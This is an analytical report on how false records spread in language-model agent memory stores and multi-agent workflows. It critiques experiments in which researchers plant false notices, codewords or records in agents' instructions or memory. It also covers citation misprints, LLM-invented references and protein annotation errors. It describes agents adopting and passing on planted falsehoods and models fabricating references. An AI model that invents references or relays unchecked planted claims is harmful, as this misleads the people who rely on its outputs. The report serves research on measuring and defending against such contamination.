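When nine of the ten initial records were false, most stores moved towards one extreme or the other. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with at least 51 per cent false records (95 per cent on average), 39 with at most 31 per cent (16 per cent on average), and only 8 in between. The overall average of 79 per cent was a poor forecast, since only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it.

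Small early differences could decide the outcome. In two runs with Gemma, the agent first received seven false records out of eight. The store ended 7 per cent false in the run where the agent then wrote the true value, and more than 99 per cent false in the run where it wrote the false one. When Chen and colleagues replaced each model with a random rule that followed the model's copy function, the simulated stores ended mostly false about as often as the real ones (for Gemma, 61 per cent of simulated stores and 68 per cent of real ones). This suggests that chance and reinforcement are enough to produce the split. The researchers could not explain why the outcome was usually decided within the first few steps.

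Errors with a shared cause are more dangerous when false records reinforce each other. A single false record may fade because an agent retrieves it alongside seven true ones, but a faulty update that writes the same error into most of the records on a subject can make the error permanent. A branching model can't represent this difference because it gives each seed the same prospects whether it arrives alone or with others.

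#### Real facts

Because the company was invented, the models had no prior knowledge of it. In another experiment, the agents answered questions about 36 real places and their capitals. When all retrieved records were false, they copied the false capital 71 per cent of the time for the places they knew least about and 41 per cent of the time for those they knew best.

Chen and colleagues then measured each run's copy rate at the steps where exactly one retrieved record was false, and compared it with the critical value of 12.5 per cent. The comparison correctly indicated whether the share of false records rose or fell in 353 of 360 runs (98 per cent). But the copy rates came from the same runs, so they were not forecasts. The stores all started 10 per cent false and only about 19 ended mostly false, so always predicting a fall could have been correct in up to 95 per cent of runs.

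#### When to verify

In a further test, the stores started with nine false records out of ten. The researchers had the agent add true records at 15 of the 150 steps and varied only the timing of those steps.

| Timing of the 15 verified records | Stores that ended mostly false |
|---|---|
| At the start | 20% |
| Spread evenly | 33% |
| At the end | 40% |
| No verified records | 47% |

Dilution is part of the explanation. Adding one true record to a store of 10 multiplies the false share by 10/11, a reduction of about 9 per cent. In a store of 150, the reduction is less than 1 per cent. An early true record also makes the next answers less likely to be false.

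The timing of verified records mattered more than their number. Adding 45 at the end left 47 per cent of stores mostly false, the same as adding none, while adding 15 at the start reduced this to 20 per cent. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, so the exact values are uncertain. With 45 verified records and 220 runs per schedule, early verification was still best and late verification worst.

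A consistency check can make contamination worse. When the agent could save an answer only if it matched the majority of the retrieved records, stores that started mostly false ended more than 99 per cent false, because the rule rejected corrections. In stores that started mostly true, the rule helped or made no difference.

#### How far the results carry over

The researchers planted the initial false records, and nine out of ten is an extreme starting point. The experiments therefore show what can happen in a contaminated store but not how often real stores become contaminated.

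The results also depend on how the agent retrieves records. When one record in ten was false at the start, 53 per cent of stores ended mostly false with random retrieval, but only 3 per cent did when a search program ranked records by their similarity to the question. When nine in ten were false, ranking raised the share from 93 to 100 per cent. The ranking returned the same eight records at nearly every step, so the store moved towards whichever kind of record, true or false, was in the majority at the start. Before applying the critical value of 1/k to a company's database, one would need to check whether its search tool keeps returning the same records.

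### When contamination causes new errors

The invented system adds 100 seeds a day no matter how many false records it already contains. That would change if developers trained the next version of the model on text contaminated by its false outputs.

Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this loop by tracking how far the public's average beliefs and the AI system's outputs each are from the truth. They call each distance *distortion*. In each period, the public's distortion becomes m times its previous value plus b times the AI system's. The factor m is larger when people repeat more of what they hear and smaller when they check more of it. The factor b is larger when people rely more on AI and smaller when someone filters its errors.

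If the AI system never retrains, the public's distortion stays bounded when m is below 1, and settles at b/(1 − m) times the AI system's. With retraining, the AI system's distortion moves towards the public's. This helps if the public is less distorted than the AI system and hurts if it is more distorted, since each then makes the other worse. Contamination therefore dies out only if b/(1 − m) is below 1, or

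m + b < 1.

Suppose m is 0.8. With b = 0.1, the public's distortion would settle at half the AI system's, so retraining reduces both. With b = 0.3, it would settle at 1.5 times the AI system's, so retraining makes both grow. Here, a model that omits retraining would wrongly predict that distortion stays bounded.

The same adjustment is easy to make in a branching model. Suppose each false record in the invented system causes 0.005 additional false outputs a day while it is available. Over 20 days, that adds 0.1 false records to the 0.8 copies, so R rises to 0.9 and the long-run total doubles to 4,000 contaminated decisions a day. At 0.01 additional false outputs a day, R reaches 1. These additional errors are hard to find because they look like ordinary seeds, which no one copied.

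Bos and Bosi's model is purely theoretical, and they don't estimate m or b from data. It also assumes that distortion is small, so it leaves out saturation and can't predict how far growth would go.

### When branching is a fair approximation

Branching works best for a new false claim with few copies, in a store where most records on the subject are true. These rough limits can help to decide whether it still applies:

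| Condition | If it fails, the branching estimate is |
|---|---|
| Fewer than one in ten of the documents that could contain the claim do so | Too high, because copies reach documents that already have it |
| An average decision relies on fewer than 0.2 false records | Too high, with double counting of more than about 10 per cent |
| Consumers read each record as often when the store grows | Too high, because new records dilute the old ones |
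| Seeds arise independently, or only the long-run average matters | Too confident, because bad days are rarer and worse |
| Consumers usually see only one copy of a claim, or ignore repetition | Too low, if several copies are more convincing than one |
| False records don't cause new errors, or R includes those errors | Too low, because the number of seeds rises with contamination |

When R is near 1, small departures from the branching model's assumptions can reverse its prediction. If a tenth of the attempts to copy a claim reach documents that already contain it, an R of 1.05 falls to about 0.95, and a chain that would grow under the model will shrink instead.

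## What has been measured in groups of language-model agents?

The models so far assume values for the adoption probability q, the write-back fraction w and the retention time T. Researchers have begun to measure related quantities by planting a piece of information in one language-model agent in a small group and recording how many other agents adopt it. They could in principle learn from such experiments whether a group is above or below the threshold, but how much they can learn depends on what they planted and what they counted as adoption.

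### How quickly a planted codeword spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a spreading model to groups of five agents. In each trial they gave one agent a randomly generated codeword and let the group exchange messages for five rounds. An agent counted as infected once its output contained the exact codeword. They ran 20 trials for each of four layouts:

- *Centralised*: a hub exchanges messages with the four other agents, which don't read one another.
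- *Layered*: the agents form a chain, and each reads only the one before it.
- *Layered with links back*: some neighbours in the chain, chosen at random, can also read in the opposite direction.
- *Decentralised*: every agent reads every other agent.

The model has two parameters. In each round, an infected agent has one chance to pass the codeword to each agent that reads it, and succeeds with probability β. An infected agent drops the codeword with probability δ per round. Each link therefore carries one reading per round, β is the chance that a reading leads to adoption and a new message (qw), and 1/δ is the retention time T in rounds. The best fits were as follows:

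| Layout | β | δ | Agents infected after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Layered | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered with links back | 0.85 | 0.02 | 82% |
| Decentralised | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The decentralised group has by far the lowest β, yet the codeword reached nearly everyone. Each agent reads four others, and if all four are infected, the chance that at least one passes the codeword on is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84 per cent, which is not far from the 92 per cent for a single link in the chain. Perhaps an agent decides only once whether to repeat the codeword, however many colleagues mention it. If so, a formula that gives each link an independent chance would produce a low β in a well-connected group even if its agents were no harder to persuade.

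The values also depend on the formula. Xie and colleagues tried a second version that adds up the influence of all infected neighbours during a round. It fitted somewhat worse and raised β to 1.00 in every layout except the decentralised one, where β was 0.39. Both versions have two adjustable parameters, fitted to only four data points per layout (the average coverage in rounds two to five). The calculation starts from the coverage after the first round and spreads it evenly over the five agents, although the trials began with a single seed.

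The near-zero recovery rate is hard to interpret because a codeword is neither true nor false, so no agent could check it against a source and find it wrong. With δ = 0.025, an agent would keep the codeword for 40 rounds on average, eight times as long as the experiment lasted. The fits measure how readily agents repeat something in their context, and agents may treat a false claim they can check quite differently.

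### A growth criterion, and chains that it misses

While few agents are infected, the model predicts that their number will eventually change by a factor of

1 − δ + βρ(A)

per round. The matrix A contains a 1 wherever one agent reads another and a 0 elsewhere. Its largest eigenvalue, ρ(A), acts as an effective number of readers per agent. The number of infected agents grows if the factor exceeds 1, which gives the criterion

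βρ(A) > δ.

Dividing both sides of βρ(A) > δ by δ gives R = βρ(A)/δ > 1, where R is the product of readings, the chance that each leads to a copy, and retention time.

In the decentralised group ρ(A) is 4, so βρ(A) is 1.48. In the centralised group ρ(A) is 2, so βρ(A) is 1.34. Both are far above δ, and the codeword did spread. But the ratio R = βρ(A)/δ would be 59 in the decentralised group, where an agent has only four others to infect, and infinite in the centralised group, where δ is zero. Xie and colleagues therefore recommend using the inequality βρ(A) > δ instead of R when δ is close to zero, and describe R as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

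The criterion fails for the chain. Since no message can ever return to an agent that has already passed it on, ρ(A) is zero. The condition becomes 0 > 0.005, which is false, and the factor of 0.995 implies a slow decline. Yet 92 per cent of the agents were infected after five rounds. Even if each agent had only one opportunity to copy the codeword, with probability 0.92, an average of

1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³ + 0.92⁴ = 4.26

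of the five agents would carry it. As with the pipelines discussed earlier, an eigenvalue of zero rules out only unlimited growth. A developer who used the criterion as a safety check would approve every chain, including one that delivers the false claim to its last agent almost every time.

### Where the error enters

In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues planted a false claim that agents could act on, an outdated notice about a data source's migration. They tested groups of three or four agents, some with a reviewer, built with six widely used software frameworks. In each group, they added the notice to one agent's standing instructions. They counted an agent as infected if it relied on the notice or passed it on, but not if it rejected it.

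When the notice started with the first agent or the coordinator, it reached every agent in five of the six frameworks and 89 per cent on average in the sixth. Two of the frameworks were chains, for which the criterion would again have predicted no growth. These figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the notice was in the first agent's own instructions and the agent was therefore unlikely to reject it.

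When the notice started with an ordinary worker instead, only 16 and 10 per cent of agents were infected on average in the two frameworks with a central coordinator. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the coordinator, through which all messages pass. But each group had four agents, so a single infected agent would already make 25 per cent. Unless the count excluded the worker that started with the notice, that worker often failed to use it at all, perhaps because the coordinator never gave it a relevant task. The difference between starting with the coordinator and starting with a worker may therefore reflect how often the first agent used the notice, as well as how far the notice spread.

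They also intervened at different times and counted the rounds in which agents had produced false content by then. The count averaged 1.0 for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. The researchers interpret this as growing resistance to correction. However, the count doesn't measure whether agents accept the correction. It would rise even if every correction succeeded immediately, because a later intervention leaves more time for false content to accumulate.

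Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, placed an error either in the task description that several agents share or in the input of a single agent. They tested three Qwen models in six kinds of workflow on questions that require facts from several documents. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when the error was in the shared description, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received it.

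Many agents read an error in the shared description directly, as with an entry in a heavily used database, while an error that one agent receives reaches the others only through that agent's messages. In these workflows, direct reading caused most of the harm. This is compatible with the large share of contamination that came from copies in the invented system, because those copies accumulate over many generations and a workflow ends after a few steps.

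The two studies measure different outcomes, so the small effect of a single-agent error doesn't contradict the nearly complete spread of the false notice. Xie and colleagues counted agents that used or repeated the notice, whereas Yu, Lu and colleagues counted wrong final answers. A group can discuss a false claim at length and still answer correctly, either because a later agent rejects the claim or because the answer doesn't depend on it.

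The effect also varied between workflows. With Qwen2.5-14B, the oldest of the three models, a shared error reduced accuracy from 38 to 8 per cent in a mesh of agents, but only from 34 to 28 per cent in a workflow with feedback rounds. The most accurate workflow under normal conditions therefore isn't necessarily the most accurate when agents share an error.

### More neighbours with the same adoption rate

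Niu and colleagues, whose model of remembered corrections appeared above, also tested how the number of neighbours affects spread. They used six instances of xAI's grok-4.3 and 36 two-answer questions about invented situations. Each agent had the correct answer from a private source with a stated reliability. The researchers planted the false answer with one agent and showed it to that agent's neighbours as a report labelled 80 per cent reliable.

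Each agent decided only once whether to accept the false answer, when it first received it. If it accepted, its neighbours received the answer next. The researchers let this continue to the end for 12 of the questions and stopped after the first generation for the rest.

| Neighbours per agent | Mean direct adoptions per seed | Exposed neighbours that adopted | Other agents misled in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
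| 2 | 0.667 | one third | 20% |
| 4 | 1.333 | one third | 33% |
| 5 | 1.667 | one third | 33% |

Each neighbour reads the false answer once, and an agent that adopts it always passes it on. So λT is the number of neighbours, w is 1, and the mean number of direct adoptions is q times the number of neighbours. Adding links increased the number of readings and left q at one third.

The adoption rate of one third resulted from the reliabilities chosen for the six private sources, which were 74, 78, 80, 82, 86 and 90 per cent. In all 420 decisions, the model followed whichever had the higher reliability, the false report or its own source. It accepted the false report when its own source had 74 or 78 per cent, answered that it was unsure at 80, and kept the correct answer otherwise, so two of the six agents were certain to adopt the false answer. If all six private sources had been at 90 per cent,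 q would have been zero, and if all six had been at 70 per cent, it would have been one.

If the two agents with the weakest sources sit next to each other in the ring, anyone can reproduce every average in the table without a language model by applying the rule by hand to each possible position of the seed. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how hallucinations spread. It confirms that grok-4.3 can apply such a rule consistently, which would be useful in a system with trustworthy reliability scores, though real messages between agents rarely come with such scores.

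The last row of the table also shows why R is hard to measure in a small group. With five neighbours, a seed led to 1.667 direct adoptions on average, well above the threshold, but every chain ended after one generation because all the other agents had already decided. Averaging successors over a whole chain would not help. If a claim reaches everyone in a group of six, five agents received it from someone else, so the average is 5/6 however contagious the claim is. Only the first adoptions, before the group runs out of new readers, can indicate how a claim would spread in a larger group.

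### The reported fall from 1.08 to 0.81

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* appears to be the only one of these studies with a reproduction number measured both above and below the threshold. Jamshidi had six agents, two each running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, answer 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. In most conditions, he also planted false claims with one or two agents or made the checker accept unsupported claims.

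Jamshidi then added a defence that checks claims, gives less weight to agents with many errors and temporarily excludes the worst of them. The share of hallucinated claims fell from 11.8 to 7.2 per cent, and the reported reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81.

The reproduction number does not come from counting copies. Jamshidi first calculates the chance that agent i adopts a claim from agent j as

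Pᵢⱼ = σ(β₁c − β₂D + β₃S).

Here c is the sender's confidence, D is the disagreement between the two agents, and S is the influence of their positions in the network. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The reproduction number is the sum of Pᵢⱼ over all pairs of agents, divided by the number of agents.

The result depends on three weights, β₁, β₂ and β₃, whose values are not given in the paper's main text. If all three terms were zero, σ would return 0.5, and an agent read by five others would have a reproduction number of 2.5, whatever it wrote. The formula also has no term for whether a claim is false. In the published algorithm, Pᵢⱼ sets the chance that agent j's output enters agent i's context, so it is closer to a probability of exposure than of adoption.

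Excluding agents lowers this number automatically. The defence disabled an average of 1.21 of the six agents. If a disabled agent's outgoing links count as zero and the other links stay the same, exclusion alone lowers the number from 1.08 to about 0.86, which is most of the drop to 0.81.

Several other results are hard to reconcile with a reproduction number as epidemiologists use the term:

- A single agent has a value of 0.34, although it has nobody to pass a claim to.
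- For groups without planted errors or other interference, one table gives 0.34 and another gives 0.04.
- Without the defence, the value rises from 0.78 with one round to 1.32 with ten. If conditions stay constant, R shouldn't depend on how long someone observes the group.
- With the defence, the hallucination rate rose by 8 per cent between the first and fifth rounds. If each round were a generation and no new errors arose, R = 0.81 would have cut the rate to 43 per cent of its starting level.

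New errors in each round could explain the last discrepancy, but the study doesn't separate new errors from copies. The growth figures are also inconsistent. When one agent received planted claims, the hallucination rate rose from 8.2 to 14.6 per cent over the five rounds, a factor of 1.78. Jamshidi defines the amplification factor as this ratio but reports it as 1.28.

The lower hallucination rate is still some evidence that the defence worked. Two people judged a sample of 1,000 claims, and the automatic checker agreed with them in 93 per cent of cases. But the defence and the measurement of its success rely on the same kind of check, so both would miss errors that the checker overlooks. The study also does not show that the defence moved the group across a threshold, because nobody counted how many new false claims each false claim produced.

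### Predicting a group from its agents

If a small group yields too few generations to observe, researchers can instead measure each agent separately and calculate what happens when the agents are connected. Yu, Lu and colleagues tested one such method, REPA. They ran each workflow twice on the same question, once with a planted error and once without. A judge model compared what each agent received and wrote in the two runs, and scored the differences from 0 to 1 for factual errors, hallucination, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance.

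The researchers then fitted two matrices for each agent. The first estimates how errors in the sources and in earlier messages change what the agent receives, and the second estimates how those changes affect what it writes. Multiplying the effects along a path through the workflow predicts the change at the end. For example, if three agents in a row each pass on 80 per cent of a difference, about 51 per cent of it remains (0.8³).

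When there are several paths, their effects add up. If the matrix W contains the effects that pass from one step to the next, the total involves the sum

I + W + W² + … + W^L,

where L is the number of links on the longest path. This resembles the earlier sum over generations, except that it stops when the workflow ends. The method can therefore describe a chain, which the criterion based on ρ(A) can't. It treats feedback as further steps, provided that the number of rounds is fixed.

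Yu, Lu and colleagues tested the predictions on questions that they had not used for fitting. They compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error and ignores the steps in between:

| | REPA | Direct regression |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the measured responses | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Mean absolute error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

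A rank correlation of 1 means that the predictions put the conditions in the right order, and 0 means that the predicted order is unrelated to the real one. So REPA is much better at ranking conditions by how strongly they respond to an error, but hardly better at predicting the size of the response. A company could use such a ranking to decide which workflow to examine first, but the contamination threshold depends on the size of the response, so two correctly ranked workflows could both be above it or both below it.

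Performance also varied by subject. Across ten sets of questions, from Roman history to machine learning, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 and the mean error from 0.02 to 0.49. The researchers needed about 100 pairs of runs to get reasonably stable estimates for one agent.

The judge model's scores are another source of uncertainty. Yu, Lu and colleagues compared them with scores from GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found agreement of 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, where 1 is perfect. They point out that the predictions used an earlier scoring procedure, so this comparison doesn't validate the scores behind the 0.84.

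Two runs can also differ even if no agent adopts the planted error. An agent that recognises the error and explains why it is wrong will write something different from what it would have written otherwise. The researchers separately score how serious the errors in each run are, and those scores can distinguish a correction from a mistake. But REPA predicts the size of the difference, which could be large whether the agent corrects the error or adopts it.

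The researchers also reversed the calculation to locate the source of a fault. They disabled one agent's function and tried to identify that agent from changes across the workflow. They found the right agent in 77 per cent of cases when they allowed for changes inherited from earlier agents, compared with 43 per cent when they looked only at local changes. The same approach might help trace a false claim to its seed, although a disabled agent affects the workflow differently from an agent that makes one plausible mistake.

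### What each study counts as adoption

The four studies use similar words for quite different observations:

| Study | What starts the spread | What counts as adoption | Does it follow one claim over several generations? | What it includes about correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, codeword | A meaningless codeword | The exact codeword appears in an output | Yes, for five rounds | A fitted rate of dropping the codeword |
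| Xie and colleagues, notice | A planted false notice | An agent relies on the notice or passes it on | Yes, within one task | Rounds with false content before an intervention |
| Niu and colleagues | A planted false answer | An agent chooses that answer | Yes, for 12 questions | Rejection on first reading, with no later change of mind |
| Jamshidi | Planted claims, a corrupted checker, or the models' own errors | A calculated probability, for the reproduction number | No, only totals per round | Checks, lower weights and exclusion |
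| Yu, Lu and colleagues | A planted error | None, since it measures differences between two runs | No, it follows differences through a workflow | Separate scores for the seriousness of errors |

These measures can't be combined into one estimate of q. The fitted 0.92 for a chain is the chance that an agent repeats a codeword, and the one third in Niu and colleagues' experiment follows from the reliability scores they chose. Xie and colleagues' measure of infection by a false notice is the closest to adoption as defined here, because it also counts agents that silently base their work on the notice. But they report how many agents were infected in the end, not how often an agent that read the notice relied on it.

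None of the four studies follows a natural seed through several generations of copying and correction. The closest data on natural seeds come from the groups in Jamshidi's study that had no planted errors or other interference. Their hallucination rate stayed between 0.5 and 0.6 per cent in all five rounds, which suggests that the models' own mistakes did not build up. However, the rate could have stayed steady because agents corrected old errors as fast as they made new ones, so that each false claim was short-lived, or because the first errors persisted through every round. The steady rate therefore gives little information about R.

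Evidence from outside these studies has other gaps. The mailing-list error in AI Village arose without being planted, but it is a single anecdote, and the experiments with self-written stores began with planted records. Niu and colleagues also mention *Contagion Networks*, which estimates the matrix of influence between agents from data. However, it studies preferences that agents pass on when they evaluate work, and these can spread without any false statements.

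The experiments with communicating agents also leave out most of what happens to stored records. An agent reads its neighbours' messages because the researchers' program delivers them, and a false claim can last only until the task ends, usually after a few rounds. The researchers therefore set the reuse rate λ and the longest possible retention time T when they design the experiment.

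## What do errors copied through citations, databases and medical evidence show?

Researchers copy from one another's reference lists, databases and reviews for years, with no set number of rounds, so errors in these sources have had time to pass through many generations of copies. Most of the errors began with people or older software rather than with language models. They include wrong page numbers, references to papers that don't exist, wrong labels on proteins, and retracted clinical trials.

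### Misprinted citations

A citation of a physics paper gives a volume, a page and a year, about ten digits in all. An author who copies these from another paper's reference list also copies any misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, looked for such misprints in about 4,300 citations of a 1973 paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. They found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 distinct misprints. The most common one appeared 78 times.

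If the first appearance of each misprint is a seed and every repetition is a copy, the share of copies is

(196 − 45)/196 = 0.77.

In the branching model, the share of copies equals R, so it is tempting to conclude that these misprints had a reproduction number of 0.77. That would be correct only under two conditions:

- All the chains have finished. Otherwise, some of the copies are still to come.
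- Identical misprints share one origin. If each of the 45 misprints had arisen twice independently, there would be 90 seeds, and the share of copies would be only 0.54.

The first condition fails because physicists continued to cite the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury's copying model shows why this matters. Each new author finds the paper through a randomly chosen earlier citation. The author takes the details from the original with probability v, and otherwise copies them from the earlier citation. (Simkin and Roychowdhury call this probability R, but in this report R is the reproduction number.) In either case, the author makes a new misprint with probability μ.

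Let F be the share of existing citations with a misprint. The next citation is misprinted if its author makes a new mistake, or copies an old one without adding another. The probability of this is

μ + (1 − v)(1 − μ)F.

In the long run, the share of misprints among new citations equals the share among old ones. Setting the expression equal to F and solving gives

F = μ/(v + μ − vμ).

For the 1973 paper, μ is about 45/4,300, or 1 per cent, and F is 196/4,300, or 4.6 per cent. The equation then gives v = 0.22, so about one author in five consulted the original. The share had not yet reached its long-run level, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 0.17.

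In this model, a misprint has no fixed reproduction number. As the number of other citations grows, each copy of the misprint gets fewer and fewer new readers but never quite runs out of them. A misprint that first appears in the nth citation has an average of (N/n)^α appearances by the Nth, where α = (1 − v)(1 − μ). With α = 0.8, a misprint that began in the 100th citation would have appeared about 20 times on average by the 4,300th, compared with fewer than twice for one that began in the 2,000th. The most common misprint may therefore be common simply because it appeared early.

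The share of copies also rises with time, even if authors' habits stay the same. With v = 20 per cent and μ = 1 per cent, the share is about 65 per cent when a paper has 100 citations and 75 per cent at 4,300, and it slowly approaches 79 per cent. The 0.77 figure therefore describes one paper's citations up to late 2002, when Simkin and Roychowdhury collected the data. We can't infer from it whether contamination would grow or die out under other conditions.

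Simkin and Roychowdhury's follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, covers twelve well-known papers. The share of misprinted citations that were copied ranged from 42 per cent for one paper to 88 per cent for another, which had 263 misprinted citations but only 32 distinct misprints. Chance could have produced this range without a large difference in citing habits, because a few early misprints that happen to be copied many times can greatly change the total for a single paper. When Simkin and Roychowdhury simulated all twelve papers with v = 0.2, the results were consistent with the real data.

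#### Does copying a citation mean not reading the paper?

Simkin and Roychowdhury concluded from the first study that only about 20 per cent of authors had read the paper they cited. Their definition of reading was generous and included anyone who had consulted the original or another trusted source while preparing the reference list. Critics replied that an author can read a paper carefully and still copy the reference to save typing. In the follow-up, Simkin and Roychowdhury conceded that they couldn't rigorously prove that copiers hadn't read the paper, but considered this the simplest explanation. The data measure where authors got ten digits from, not whether the same authors would have copied a false claim about the paper's results.

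Critics also suggested that authors might make the same misprint by chance. The first study dismissed this because it took a four-digit page number with one wrong digit to have 10,000 possible misprints. The correct number is 36, since each of the four digits has nine wrong alternatives. The follow-up more realistically put the probability of a particular likely misprint at one in 50. Among 196 misprints, this would produce about 4 identical ones by chance. Producing 78 would require a probability of about 40 per cent, which seems very unlikely for a typing error. Chance could still account for some of the misprints that appeared only two or three times.

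Two other objections affect the numbers more. Some repeated misprints came from the same author, who may have reused an old reference list. When Simkin and Roychowdhury counted all repetitions among papers with a shared author as one, the number of misprints fell by 39 from 196, and the share of copies fell from 77 to 71 per cent. The citation database also introduced errors. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 supposed misprints in the original articles and found that 16 were correct there. Identical database errors would look like copying by authors.

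Other researchers had already noticed the same habit. Simkin and Roychowdhury recount in *Theory of citing* (2011) that Broadus examined 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and a work whose title the book had misquoted, and 34 of them repeated the mistake. Hoerman and Nowicke followed a quotation from the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had distorted in three places, changing its meaning. Six of the seven later papers that cited the sociologists and used the quotation repeated all three distortions. The sample is very small, but these errors are closer to a contaminated decision than a wrong page number is, because the writers passed on a false account of what Ortega had written.

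### Invented references

A language model that helps write a paper can produce a reference to a work that doesn't exist. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for such cases. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which mainly hold papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, which holds journal articles on medicine and biology.

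They searched for each title in two scholarly databases, then searched Google Scholar for any they hadn't found. Some real works will not turn up in these searches, perhaps because the reference is garbled or no database lists the work. The researchers therefore used the failure rate from before the spread of language models as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented references. This method estimates how many references in a whole collection are invented, but can't identify with certainty which ones.

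| Collection | Estimated share of references that were invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate the 2025 total at 146,932. Their data end in August, so they assumed that the trends continued for the rest of the year.

*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes a second large audit, in which Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimated twice as many for PubMed Central in a single month. Part of the difference is probably because Topaz and colleagues checked only references with a digital identifier, which a language model that invents a paper may not supply. Both groups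 found a steep rise. In the Topaz audit, the share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

#### How many pass the checks?

Zhao and colleagues compared papers on arXiv with 30,981 that its moderators had rejected, and found that 78.8 per cent of all invented references were in the accepted papers. The rejected papers had 4.5 times the rate of invented references. The moderators don't systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected the papers containing the other 21.2 per cent because those papers were poor in other ways.

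This moderation removes about a fifth of the seeds but doesn't change R, because it doesn't affect the invented references already in accepted papers.

Journals caught even fewer. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions, and found that 85.3 per cent of the references counted as invented remained. If some of these were real works missing from the databases, the survival rate for invented ones could be lower, since editors had no reason to remove a real reference. Multiplying the two percentages wouldn't give the share that passes both checks, because they come from different collections.

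The invented references were spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with at least half their references unmatched rose by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to 10 per cent) rose by 3.6 points. Editors therefore can't solve the problem by rejecting a few obviously bad papers.

Automatic checks could catch more, but they also flag many good references. Badalova and Mayr tested five tools on 104 references, 33 of which they had found to be invented or otherwise faulty. RefChecker caught 32 of the 33, but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. HalluCiteChecker wrongly flagged 20, but missed 15 of the faulty ones. If one reference in 300 is invented and a tool flags half of the real ones, an editor would have to check about 150 false alarms for each invented reference. Editors could still use such tools to narrow the search, and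 the false-alarm rate may be lower in ordinary papers than in this small test.

#### Do other authors copy them?

Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even if it can't find the work itself. Zhao and colleagues found unmatched references that already had such an entry because another paper had cited them. The rate of these references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. This suggests that authors have begun to copy invented references from one another, or to find them in Google Scholar and take the entry as proof that the work exists.

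However, the entries don't prove copying. Two authors who ask the same language model about the same topic may receive the same invented title, just as a thousand agents with the same model may misread the same certificate. The two citations would then be separate seeds. A preprint and its journal version can also cite the same invented work, which adds a second record even though no second author relied on it. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to find out where each author got the reference.

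The method could also miss the invented works that are cited most often. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed consistent evidence that several papers had cited a work with that title. This was a reasonable way to avoid flagging real but obscure works, but an invented work with enough citations would pass the same test. Suppose that authors cite 100 invented works once each and another one 50 times, making 150 invented citations, of which 49 are repetitions. If the test accepts the work with 50 citations, the method counts 100 invented citations and no repetitions. A low count of repetitions would therefore not be good evidence that R is low.

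An author who checks a doubtful reference in Google Scholar faces the same problem. The first author to look up an invented work finds nothing, but a later one may find an entry with several citations. The adoption probability q then rises with the number of copies, as it did in the experiments with agents that retrieved several false records at once. q wouldn't rise this way if authors insisted on seeing the work itself.

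### Wrong labels in protein databases

Biologists can read a protein's sequence much faster than they can find out what the protein does. So when a new sequence enters a database, they or their software usually look for a similar sequence and copy its *annotation*, the description of its function. The copied annotation may be false because the two proteins have different functions despite their similarity, which creates a seed, or because the older protein's annotation was already false, which creates a copy.

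According to *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, only about 7,000 of 214,000 enzyme annotations (about 3 per cent) in one major database were based on experiments in 2017. The others came from computer programs, which often learn from annotations that earlier programs produced.

#### The model and its long-run error share

Gilks, Audit and others developed a probabilistic model of this process in 2002. Audit summarises its main result as a "systematic deterioration of database quality". A second paper by Gilks, Audit and colleagues, *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), applied the theory to databases with several levels.

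The equation for misprints describes a much simplified version of the process and is enough to show why quality deteriorates. Suppose that each new annotation rests on an experiment with probability v and otherwise copies one randomly chosen existing annotation. In either case, it acquires a new error with probability μ. Nobody corrects anything. The long-run share of wrong annotations is again μ/(v + μ − vμ):

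| Annotations that rest on experiments | New errors per annotation | Long-run share of wrong annotations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 9% |
| 3% | 1% | 25% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 14% |
| None | 1% | 100% |

In this model, if 3 per cent of annotations come from experiments and copying carries a 1 per cent risk of new errors, a quarter of all annotations are eventually wrong. Without experiments, all of them eventually are. Copying never corrects a wrong annotation, so only new experiments can reduce the share that are wrong.

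The totals are large because copying from a single source keeps the share of false records almost constant. The critical copy rate, 1/k, is 1 here because each annotation draws on one record, and the actual rate is just below that, at 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.96. When the database grows tenfold, existing errors lose only about 9 per cent of their share, while new errors continue to be added.

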